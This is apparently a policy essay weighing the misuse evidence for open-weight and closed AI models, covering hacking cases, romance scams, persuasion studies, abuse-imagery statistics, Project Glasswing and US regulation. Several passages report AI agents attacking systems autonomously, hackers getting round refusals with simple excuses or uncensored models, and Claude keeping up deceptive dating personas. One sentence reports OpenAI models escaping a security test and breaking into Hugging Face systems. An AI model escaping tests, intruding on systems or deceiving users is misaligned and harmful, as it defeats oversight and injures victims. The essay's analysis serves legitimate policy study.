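In July 2026, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had set up an AI agent to attack computers without supervision. The agent used a DeepSeek model to decide what to do and took orders through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 could study the operation because the agent accidentally exposed the hacker's files on the internet while carrying out one of those orders.

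Unit 42 recovered one session, from 7 May, and found no instructions from the hacker after the initial task. The agent chose a program with a known flaw and searched for copies of it online, but the one vulnerable copy it identified had settings that blocked the attack. It then compared ten kinds of software, picked a much more widely used program and checked about 40 addresses in China. Three had vulnerable versions, but the agent couldn't break into any of them.

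The hacker did all the confirmed damage by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. AI may have helped with some of this. The hacker had given OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, access to folders containing attack programs under development, but Unit 42 recovered no record of what Codex did there.

Unit 42 thinks the agent failed only narrowly, because the same attacks could have worked on systems with weaker settings. It also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target research in minutes. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such attacks, so Unit 42 has a reason to stress the danger. Still, the agent changed its plan sensibly after a failure, and an attacker who can repeat the process cheaply needs only a few careless targets.

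DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but this hacker's agent used DeepSeek's own hosted service instead, so DeepSeek could have refused the requests or closed the account. OpenAI did both with an account that it believes was linked to the campaign. The case is therefore better evidence of weak safeguards on a hosted service than of harm from downloadable weights. Still, because the weights are public, a hacker banned by DeepSeek could have looked for another company that hosts the same model.

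### Break-ins with closed models

A month earlier, the research group OALABS had described a much less skilled hacker who got further with closed models. The group recovered more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from a server the hacker had used. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he often gave vague instructions and left Claude to work out the rest, and he easily bypassed most of the agents' safeguards.

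The sessions document break-ins at 14 or more companies, but Help Net Security reports that nothing in them confirms the attacker made any money. He showed his inexperience by asking Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name. The case is strong evidence that a model can supply skills an attacker lacks, although nobody knows how many companies he would have breached without one.

Other attackers have used closed models on a larger scale. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that one person took hundreds of millions of citizens' records from nine Mexican government agencies. In 2025 a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a suspected affiliate of the criminal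 group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out a serious break-in without any criminal directing them. They escaped from a security test in which the company had deliberately relaxed their safeguards, then broke into real systems at Hugging Face. Cisco Talos, a security research team, concludes that models can now attack on their own and that criminals will soon direct them to do so.

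### Are these attacks getting more serious?

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a score from 0 to 100:

risk score = threat posed by the user + help from the model + actual or potential impact

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The three parts of the score are added together, so an account can get a substantial score without any known victim. The rise therefore doesn't show that successful attacks became more common. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the change.

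Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the other parts of the score, which measures how worrying an account is. Talos looked instead at results, using AI session logs that hackers had left exposed. It found that novices built working tools but achieved little with them, while experts built highly effective ones. A model may let a beginner attempt things that only experts used to try, without making the beginner as successful as an expert.

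Talos also offers the best sign that openness can matter in hacking. The hackers mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), and often overcame refusals with simple excuses. But when one model kept refusing to help, a Spanish-speaking hacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In at least one of the attacks that followed, the agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users.

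Talos doesn't name the uncensored model. It was probably an altered open-weight one, since Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. If so, an open-weight model let this hacker continue after a closed model's safeguards had worked.

### Romance scams

The most detailed evidence on fraud concerns "romance-baiting", in which criminals build an emotional relationship with someone online and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. Many of the people who write the messages are trafficking victims held in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in these operations, from trafficked workers to managers and money launderers.

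From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate, polish their messages and draft replies. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Running an open model on the gang's own computers would also have avoided that risk, but ChatGPT was evidently good enough and easy to get.

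The interviewees knew of no scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through an API, and senior staff handled the final stage, when the victim hands over money. But about 87% of the staff in one compound's operation worked on the earlier conversations, which are mostly scripted text, so they are easy to automate.

Gressel and colleagues tested how well a model could do this work in a week-long experiment with 22 volunteers. Each volunteer chatted with a person and with an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the humans persuaded 18% (about four).

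The result is striking, but the trial was very small. The humans were university employees with six hours of training, so experienced criminals would probably have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the volunteers reported significantly more trust in the AI, which supports the conclusion that a model can handle this part of a scam at least as well as a lightly trained person.

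By April 2026 a Chinese app studio had automated such conversations. Anthropic found that the studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. The studio hired real people mainly for things Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. Claude almost never broke character, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign that the user was paying for a deception.

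Anthropic doesn't say how much money the users lost. Totals for all online fraud are a poor guide to the harm from AI. Gressel and colleagues, for example, cite a figure of more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency that passed through accounts linked to scams over four years. That is the total laundered, with or without AI, and language models became the scammers' main writing tool only in 2024. To estimate AI's contribution, somebody would have to work out how much the same gangs would have stolen without it.

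### How persuasive are the models?

Larger experiments have measured persuasion in politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed a political issue by text with either a human or a leading closed model. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The table gives the average shift in percentage points, relative to that of people who chatted about something neutral.

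| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on how the AI argued | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

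*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments on smaller models, with 76,977 participants. The researchers raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across all the models, the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

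The small model was paired with a closed one, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that small open models are enough for propaganda. At each turn the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a specially trained version of GPT-4o picked the one most likely to change the participant's mind. Somebody who wanted to avoid closed models entirely would have to train an open one to pick the replies, which the experiments did not test. Puri's simulations suggest that computing power would not be the obstacle.

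These experiments measure what models can do in conversations that researchers arranged, but a real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to a chatbot for several minutes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which combines two experiments with 3,208 participants, found that short warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes and beliefs by about 48%. A propagandist won't display such a warning, so it would have to come from a platform, a school or a public campaign.

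### Sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children. The foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it. Headlines about its 2025 figures have differed widely because they relied on counts of different things.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
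|---|---|---|---|
| AI images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | 14% |
| AI videos only | 13 | 3,443 | 26,385% |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | 154% |

The 14% comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and the 2024 total in the table is calculated from it. The last row comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images, so the numbers of reports and images don't necessarily rise together.

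The increase in videos is calculated correctly, but from a base of only 13. Judging by the counts, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. So the main change in 2025 was a shift to video, which AI could now generate realistically. The IWF also put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

AI still accounts for a small share of child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* counts 63,682 criminal videos, about 18 times the number of AI-generated videos. Newer figures suggest that faked images of British children are becoming more common. In the first half of 2026, children sent 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children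 rise in the UK*. Some of those images may not have been made with AI.

AI-generated abuse images can harm real children. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) have found models trained on pictures of known victims, including a woman now in her twenties whose abuse ended when she was eight. Anyone with a model trained on her pictures can keep producing new images of her.

### Why openness matters most here

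The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders who generate sexual abuse imagery. This is its analysts' judgement, and they haven't published the share of images that came from open models. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools, but they rely partly on earlier IWF work, so the two statements are not independent.

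The offenders' behaviour is better evidence. On the dark-web forums the IWF monitors, they advise each other not to use hosted services because they worry that a company could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban members who try. Offenders also want to alter the models, which they can do on an ordinary computer. In December 2025 analysts found 202 modified models on one forum, some made to reproduce the faces of particular children.

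Sexual abuse imagery is the clearest case of harm tied to openness. The offenders in these cases choose open models because public weights let them work in private, avoid filters, and retrain a model and pass it on. Closed models were usually enough for the hacking and fraud cases. The harm from abuse imagery also follows directly from the model's output. A hacker's program may fail and a scam message may go unanswered, but an abusive image of a real child is harmful as soon as somebody makes and shares it.

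But the models in question are image and video generators rather than language models, so the case is little evidence of what publishing the weights of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would do. Restrictions on large language models would not affect these image models. Language models play a smaller part in this kind of abuse. The IWF has found chatbots that encourage users to act out the sexual abuse of children, and AI-generated abuse images on a chatbot service.

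Closed services can also produce abusive images. The IWF says some companies have launched image tools without adequate safeguards, and that a single app can now produce them with very little effort. Offenders who care less about secrecy than the forum members do may use these tools instead.

### What nobody sees

Records of misuse are biased toward closed models because developers can see how people use them. Anthropic could study 832 accounts because the activity took place on its own service, but no developer has such records for a downloaded model.

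The Talos study has a similar bias. It used logs left behind by tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which mainly give access to closed models. Most of the hackers in such a sample would be expected to use closed models, so the finding that they did doesn't show what hackers in general use.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. To get from recorded cases to actual ones, divide by the share that somebody detects:

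actual cases = recorded cases / share detected

Suppose investigators detect one in five cases of misuse involving closed models but only one in a hundred involving open ones. A record of 100 closed cases and 5 open ones would then mean 500 actual cases of each. Nobody knows the detection rates, so we can't tell from the record which kind of model causes more harm.

Some evidence is less affected because it doesn't come from AI developers. Gressel and colleagues asked people directly what they used, and all 34 named ChatGPT. OALABS and Unit 42 each found a hacker through the hacker's own mistakes, and neither hacker appears to have relied on a downloaded model. This suggests that the preference for closed models and hosted services is at least partly real. These models and services are capable and convenient, and their safeguards have often been easy to get round.

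Developers also choose which cases of misuse to publish. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable ones and not typical. Such reports make a company look vigilant and support the argument for keeping models closed, though they also show that its safeguards failed. Unit 42 did not cite DeepSeek as a source of information about the Zhuhai hacker's requests, which DeepSeek could presumably have seen. A closed model can therefore look more dangerous than a hosted open model because its developer publishes more about misuse.

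A developer may see little of how language models are misused. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system was already in use and runs language models on the operator's own machines, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account did not affect it. If the consultant had also written the software with a downloaded model, Anthropic could not have discovered the system.

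Better safeguards on closed models could make the record even less complete. Anthropic describes a platform for virologists whose developers programmed it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. If hackers and fraudsters likewise move to models that run on their own computers, the number of recorded cases could fall while the actual number stays the same.

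## What good does openness do, and does it help defenders?

Most benefits of openness come from the same features that make open models hard to control, so a developer can't keep the benefits and remove the risks. For example, a hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company, but the same privacy hides a criminal's use of the model. How much people gain from an open model depends on what the developer publishes besides the weights, and on whether people have the computers to use what is published.

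### Research and scrutiny

Of the benefits of openness, research on how models work most clearly depends on access to weights. To find out why a model gives a certain answer, a researcher can record the numbers passing through its network as it processes the question, change some of them, and check whether the answer changes. An API normally returns only text, so outsiders can't do this with a closed model unless its developer gives them special access. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work requires weights. Outside tests of tamper-resistant training also require them, because the testers have to retrain the model.

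Having the weights also keeps experiments repeatable. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can rerun a study that used them. They also mention researchers who used unfiltered models to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

Outsiders can use a model's weights to check some of its developer's claims, as CAISI did when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. But the weights don't show what the model was trained on. Researchers have to compare a model with its training data to learn whether it exaggerates a prejudice in the data or had already seen a benchmark's questions. Few prominent open developers publish that data, so this kind of scrutiny is mostly limited to the rarer, fully open models.

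| Aim | Are the weights enough? | What else people need |
|---|---|---|
| Study a model's internal workings | Usually | Copies saved during training, to see how an ability developed |
| Repeat someone's tests of a model | Yes | The test questions and settings |
| Repeat the training | No | Training data and code |
| Trace a bias, or check for leaked test questions | No | Training data |
| Keep sensitive data in the building | Yes | A machine that can run the model |
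| Adapt a model to a neglected language | Yes | Text in that language |
| Sell cheaper access to a model | Yes | A licence that allows it |
| Judge a model's effects on its users | No | Records of use, which the developer of an open model mostly lacks too |

### Privacy, price and language

Private use requires only the weights and a suitable machine, but the machine can be a serious obstacle. A clinic can run a small model on one graphics card. Kimi K3 is far too large for that, so most clinics that wanted to use it would have to rent hardware, which would put their patients' data on someone else's computers.

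Open models are often much cheaper to use, as DeepSeek V4-Pro was in AISI's hacking tests. Openness explains only part of this, because DeepSeek could have charged as little for a closed model. But other companies can also sell access to V4-Pro, which makes it hard for DeepSeek to raise the price.

Languages with few speakers are a small market, so the largest companies may neglect them. When a model's weights are open, a local team can fine-tune it instead of paying to train a new one. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 project by Pipatanakul and colleagues that did this for Thai. The team still needs text to train on, which is often scarce for these languages.

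### Who gains power?

A government can also override a company's control over who uses its model. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the think tank CSIS, describes how an abrupt US order in 2026 forced Anthropic to cut off access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models broadly, although the White House was trying to exclude foreign firms. Such an order could not disable copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

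Open weights also let more people decide how a model should behave, since a school or a newspaper can retrain one to suit its own needs. This does transfer power, but much more over the use of models than over their production. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a count of significant AI models developed in 2025, with 59 from the United States, 35 from China, and one each from France and Britain. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A country that adopts them depends less on American companies and can keep what it has downloaded, but it still relies on a few foreign developers for better models.

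It is less clear whether openness makes the world's software more varied. Kapoor and colleagues expect it to, because people can adapt open models in different directions. They compare relying on a single model to relying on a few kinds of processor, which made the Meltdown and Spectre flaws of 2018 so widespread. Tse and colleagues warn that openness can instead make software more uniform. If thousands of products use the same few open models, a flaw in one model ends up in every product built on it. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how many different models people choose.

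### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open models often argue from the success of open-source software, but in important respects their reasoning doesn't carry over to AI. Anyone can read the code of Linux or Firefox, so many people look for flaws. When somebody finds one, the maintainers publish a fix that protects every user who installs it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same reasoning applies to AI.

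Weights are much harder to read than source code. A reviewer can't open a file of 2.8 trillion numbers and find the line that makes a model give bad medical advice. Outsiders learn about a model mainly by testing it. They can also test closed models, though less freely.

The larger difference is that people may not adopt a fix for an open model. Firefox users have a reason to update because a flaw in the browser endangers them. But a model's ability to write attacks endangers other people, so a criminal who runs the model has no reason to switch to a safer version. Legitimate businesses may not switch either because, as Tse and colleagues note, nothing obliges them to.

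Improvements to open models are also harder to share than improvements to open-source software. Programmers who improve Linux can send their changes to a shared project, but companies that fine-tune a model usually end up with separate versions. The original developer also doesn't see users' conversations with the model, which closed developers use to learn what to improve. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that techniques for merging models may recover some of the advantage of pooling improvements.

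The remaining part of the argument is that open models can help people defend other software. Uren reports that security researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models, even ones weaker than frontier models. Aisle, a security company, combines closed models with open ones it has fine-tuned on its own expertise. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one.

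Defenders also have a reason to prefer models that don't refuse. A closed model strict enough to stop criminals will often stop testers hired by a system's owner, because their requests look alike. Surnow says prominent security researchers have complained that this makes public models almost useless to them. An open model avoids these refusals for testers and criminals alike.

### Why biology is different

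In hacking, attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws. The software's maker has an advantage because it can search new code before outsiders see it. But once a flaw is public, speed matters. Surnow puts the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its use as a weapon at 2.3 years in 2018 and 1.5 days in 2026. Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed that publishing a fix can itself help attackers.

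In biology, defenders can't respond nearly as fast. A model that helps somebody make a virus might also help a scientist design a vaccine, but most of the work after that is trials, manufacturing and distribution, which publishing a model's weights does little to speed up. The response to Covid-19 was exceptionally quick, and Britain still gave its first vaccinations outside trials in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

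The argument that openness helps defenders is reasonably good for hacking and much weaker for biology. Even in hacking, it holds better for some defenders than others. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) describes water and gas suppliers that have struggled to update their technology. Fixes that reach browsers in days may take far longer to reach these suppliers' systems.

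### A head start for defenders

If a closed model has a dangerous ability, the capability lag gives its developer a chance to help defenders first. Selected organisations get the model early and repair what they can before an open model catches up. AISI calls this a "preparation time". For any one flaw, it is long enough if

time to find + time to fix + time to install < head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public and let defenders use it through *Project Glasswing* (2026). Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and six other organisations joined as launch partners. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

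The restriction was incomplete and temporary. Surnow mentions reports of unauthorised use. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic's Mythos rollout turns patch speed into a board test*, Fable 5 passes some requests about hacking to a weaker model, while Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went to a small group. In October Anthropic began offering security professionals who pass its checks three levels of access to its strongest models.

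### How large was the jump?

The case for holding Mythos Preview back depends on how much it could do that public models couldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding flaws from developing exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws.

Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they relied on tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

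The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing also brought a lot of money for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The curl project had already used several AI tools when it tried Mythos Preview. The model reported five problems, but only one was a security flaw, and it was minor. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at telling which flaws were serious.

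This supports selective access fairly well. Exploit development is the skill an attacker needs most, and Anthropic held back the model that was clearly better at it. Defenders without access could still use public models to search for flaws. But they were less able to build working exploits, which prove that a flaw is real and save people from checking false alarms.

### What defenders fixed

Early on, Anthropic reported fixes for a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and for a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run FFmpeg's faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over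 ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, moved much more slowly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in these projects, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for May.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
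|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The situation is probably better than that, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, many flaws are minor, and some fixes go unannounced. But a fix protects only the people who install it.

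Anthropic says maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. The industry then usually waits about 45 days before publishing details, so that users can install the fix. The two periods add up to about two months, well within a lag of four to seven months. But the two-week average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed. The rest were waiting in a queue, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

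Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Glasswing's records almost five months after its launch, around the time GLM-5.3 was approaching Mythos Preview's level. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells competing information about flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own data.

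The head start therefore helped most where those who received the model could also change the code. In three weeks, companies used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, largely in their own software. Sending fixes with bug reports may help volunteers too. In a parallel scheme with OpenAI, Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in open-source projects and 466 accepted fixes, or 23%. That is about twice Anthropic's share, although the two schemes cover different projects.

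So far, the surge in known flaws has not led to a similar surge in attacks. Brinqa, a security company that has tracked the figures monthly since April, found in its September data that discoveries of flaws had reached a record but exploitation had stayed flat. This doesn't show that Project Glasswing prevented attacks, since attackers may not have needed new flaws.

### Who was left out

The first partners were mainly large American companies. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) notes that AISI also got access and that Anthropic had offered the EU access after talks. British banks received the model at the end of April, according to Computer Weekly. Most other governments and central banks had no access, and Chatham House warns that they could come to depend on US firms for their security.

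Some of those left out were in the United States. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports complaints from companies that make control systems for industrial machinery. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare.

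Surnow argues that this kind of selection will hurt small and foreign firms most. Partners are chosen because they are important and already have strong security, and small firms rarely do. Many small firms couldn't pay for the computing or the staff even if they were admitted. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) raises a similar concern about poorer economies, because attackers may turn to regions with weaker defences.

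One reply is that people can benefit from a model without having access to it. If Mozilla uses the model to fix Firefox, a shop in Nairobi gets the same update as a bank in New York. This is a good answer for widely used software that updates itself, but not for a program that one company wrote for its own use or for old equipment that nobody maintains.

Another reply is that excluded organisations have other options. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that a company refused Mythos could run an ordinary public model on its own code and still find plenty of flaws. For many firms, basic precautions matter more. According to Verizon figures cited by Axios, at least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a software flaw, so finding every flaw would not stop the rest. Surnow proposes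 that AI companies or trusted third parties scan the systems of firms without security staff, which would help those firms without giving them the model.

Supporters of openness can answer that published weights end the exclusion. GLM-5.3 gave defenders outside Project Glasswing a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks, and no company could refuse them access. But criminals could download it too, and a small water company with nobody to run the model or install fixes gained little.

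## What can governments and developers do about the spread?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, but governments and companies can act before that point and after it.

| Where someone can act | Example | What it could stop or reduce | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Limits on chip sales, filtering of training data | New large models, or dangerous knowledge in them | Existing models, small models, developers who don't filter |
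| Before release | Worst-case tests, staged release | Publication of a model that tests show to be dangerous | Dangers nobody tested for, developers who don't take part |
| Hosting sites and cloud providers | Removing a model's page, refusing a customer | Casual misuse, and misuse of models too big to run at home | Small models on private computers, hosts in other countries |
| The point of misuse | Screening DNA orders, delaying suspicious payments | Harm that requires a supplier or a bank | Harm that requires neither, such as abuse images |
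| Society's defences | Software updates, disease surveillance, vaccines | Some of the damage, whichever model the attacker used | Harm that spreads faster than people can respond |

### Chips and hosts

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers have found ways round the rules. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who accused Moonshot AI of distillation, has also said the company got advanced chips directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) has analysed the rule.

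Chip controls may delay a developer's next model, but they may also give it another reason to publish the weights of its current one. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve their users while training the next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the model for users.

Cloud companies have more influence over large open models than over small ones, because most people who want to use a large model like Kimi K3 have to rent hardware or buy access from a host. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act, and that governments should abandon export controls that don't work.

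So far these firms seem to check very little. Microsoft said publicly that it had tested DeepSeek R1, but Just Security identifies no other case of a major American provider saying this about a specific Chinese model. Microsoft now leaves the safety evaluation of such models to the customer, according to its documentation. The article recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that houses CAISI, write testing standards. Hosts could adopt them voluntarily at first, and government contracts could require them later. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong CAISI that regularly tests Chinese models.

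The Commerce Department could also ban American firms from hosting Chinese models. It has used the same powers against the Russian company Kaspersky, whose antivirus software it banned in 2024, and against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. A hosting ban would make large Chinese models harder to use in the United States, but it would not affect hosts abroad or anyone running a small model at home.

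### The point of misuse

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists this screening among the main obstacles to making weapons, along with practical expertise, laboratory access, materials and equipment. It argues that these obstacles matter more than whether a model can produce the text.

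Screening works the same way whichever model the customer used, even one downloaded years ago. In the trials of novices, models helped much more at the computer than in the laboratory, which suggests that screening is aimed at the right stage. If the physical steps are the hard part, they are a good place to stop an attacker. But screening can't stop someone who orders from a company that doesn't screen, and it may miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in the database.

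Hacking has no comparable supplier, so more depends on society's defences. These also work against every model, but they are slow to improve. By November, only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software had a known fix. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend combining these defences with technical safeguards and new standards, which is sensible because each of them can fail.

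### The law in the United States

The US has mostly watched open models without restricting them. In 2024 NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government gather evidence on open weights and be ready to act, but not restrict them yet. It recognised that rival countries could learn from the design of open models and use them in military planning, which would undercut export controls on chips. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* mentions SB 1047, a California bill from the same year that the governor vetoed, as one attempt to limit the distribution of open models.

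In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control but exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, as AI Central notes.

Current US policy is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The test sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Because the threshold depends on hacking, a model that is dangerous in biology could still fall below it. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the order disclaims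 any authority to require developers to get a licence before building or distributing a model.

Officials previewed the framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. People who attended the briefings told Axios that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. Limiting the framework to closed-source models exempts open models from testing before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as applying only to open models made by US companies. The difference has little practical effect while the framework is voluntary, because Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer.

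The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open models. Fortune (2026) found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

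Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles, so treating them identically would create paperwork without giving equal protection. The life cycles are different, but because nobody can recall an open model, the difference is a better argument for testing it early than for not testing it. Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

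Even a compulsory American test wouldn't cover many of the models that worry the US government most. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy adviser Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government can test Chinese models without their developers' help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but it can't make Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, wait for the results before releasing a model.

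### The law in the European Union

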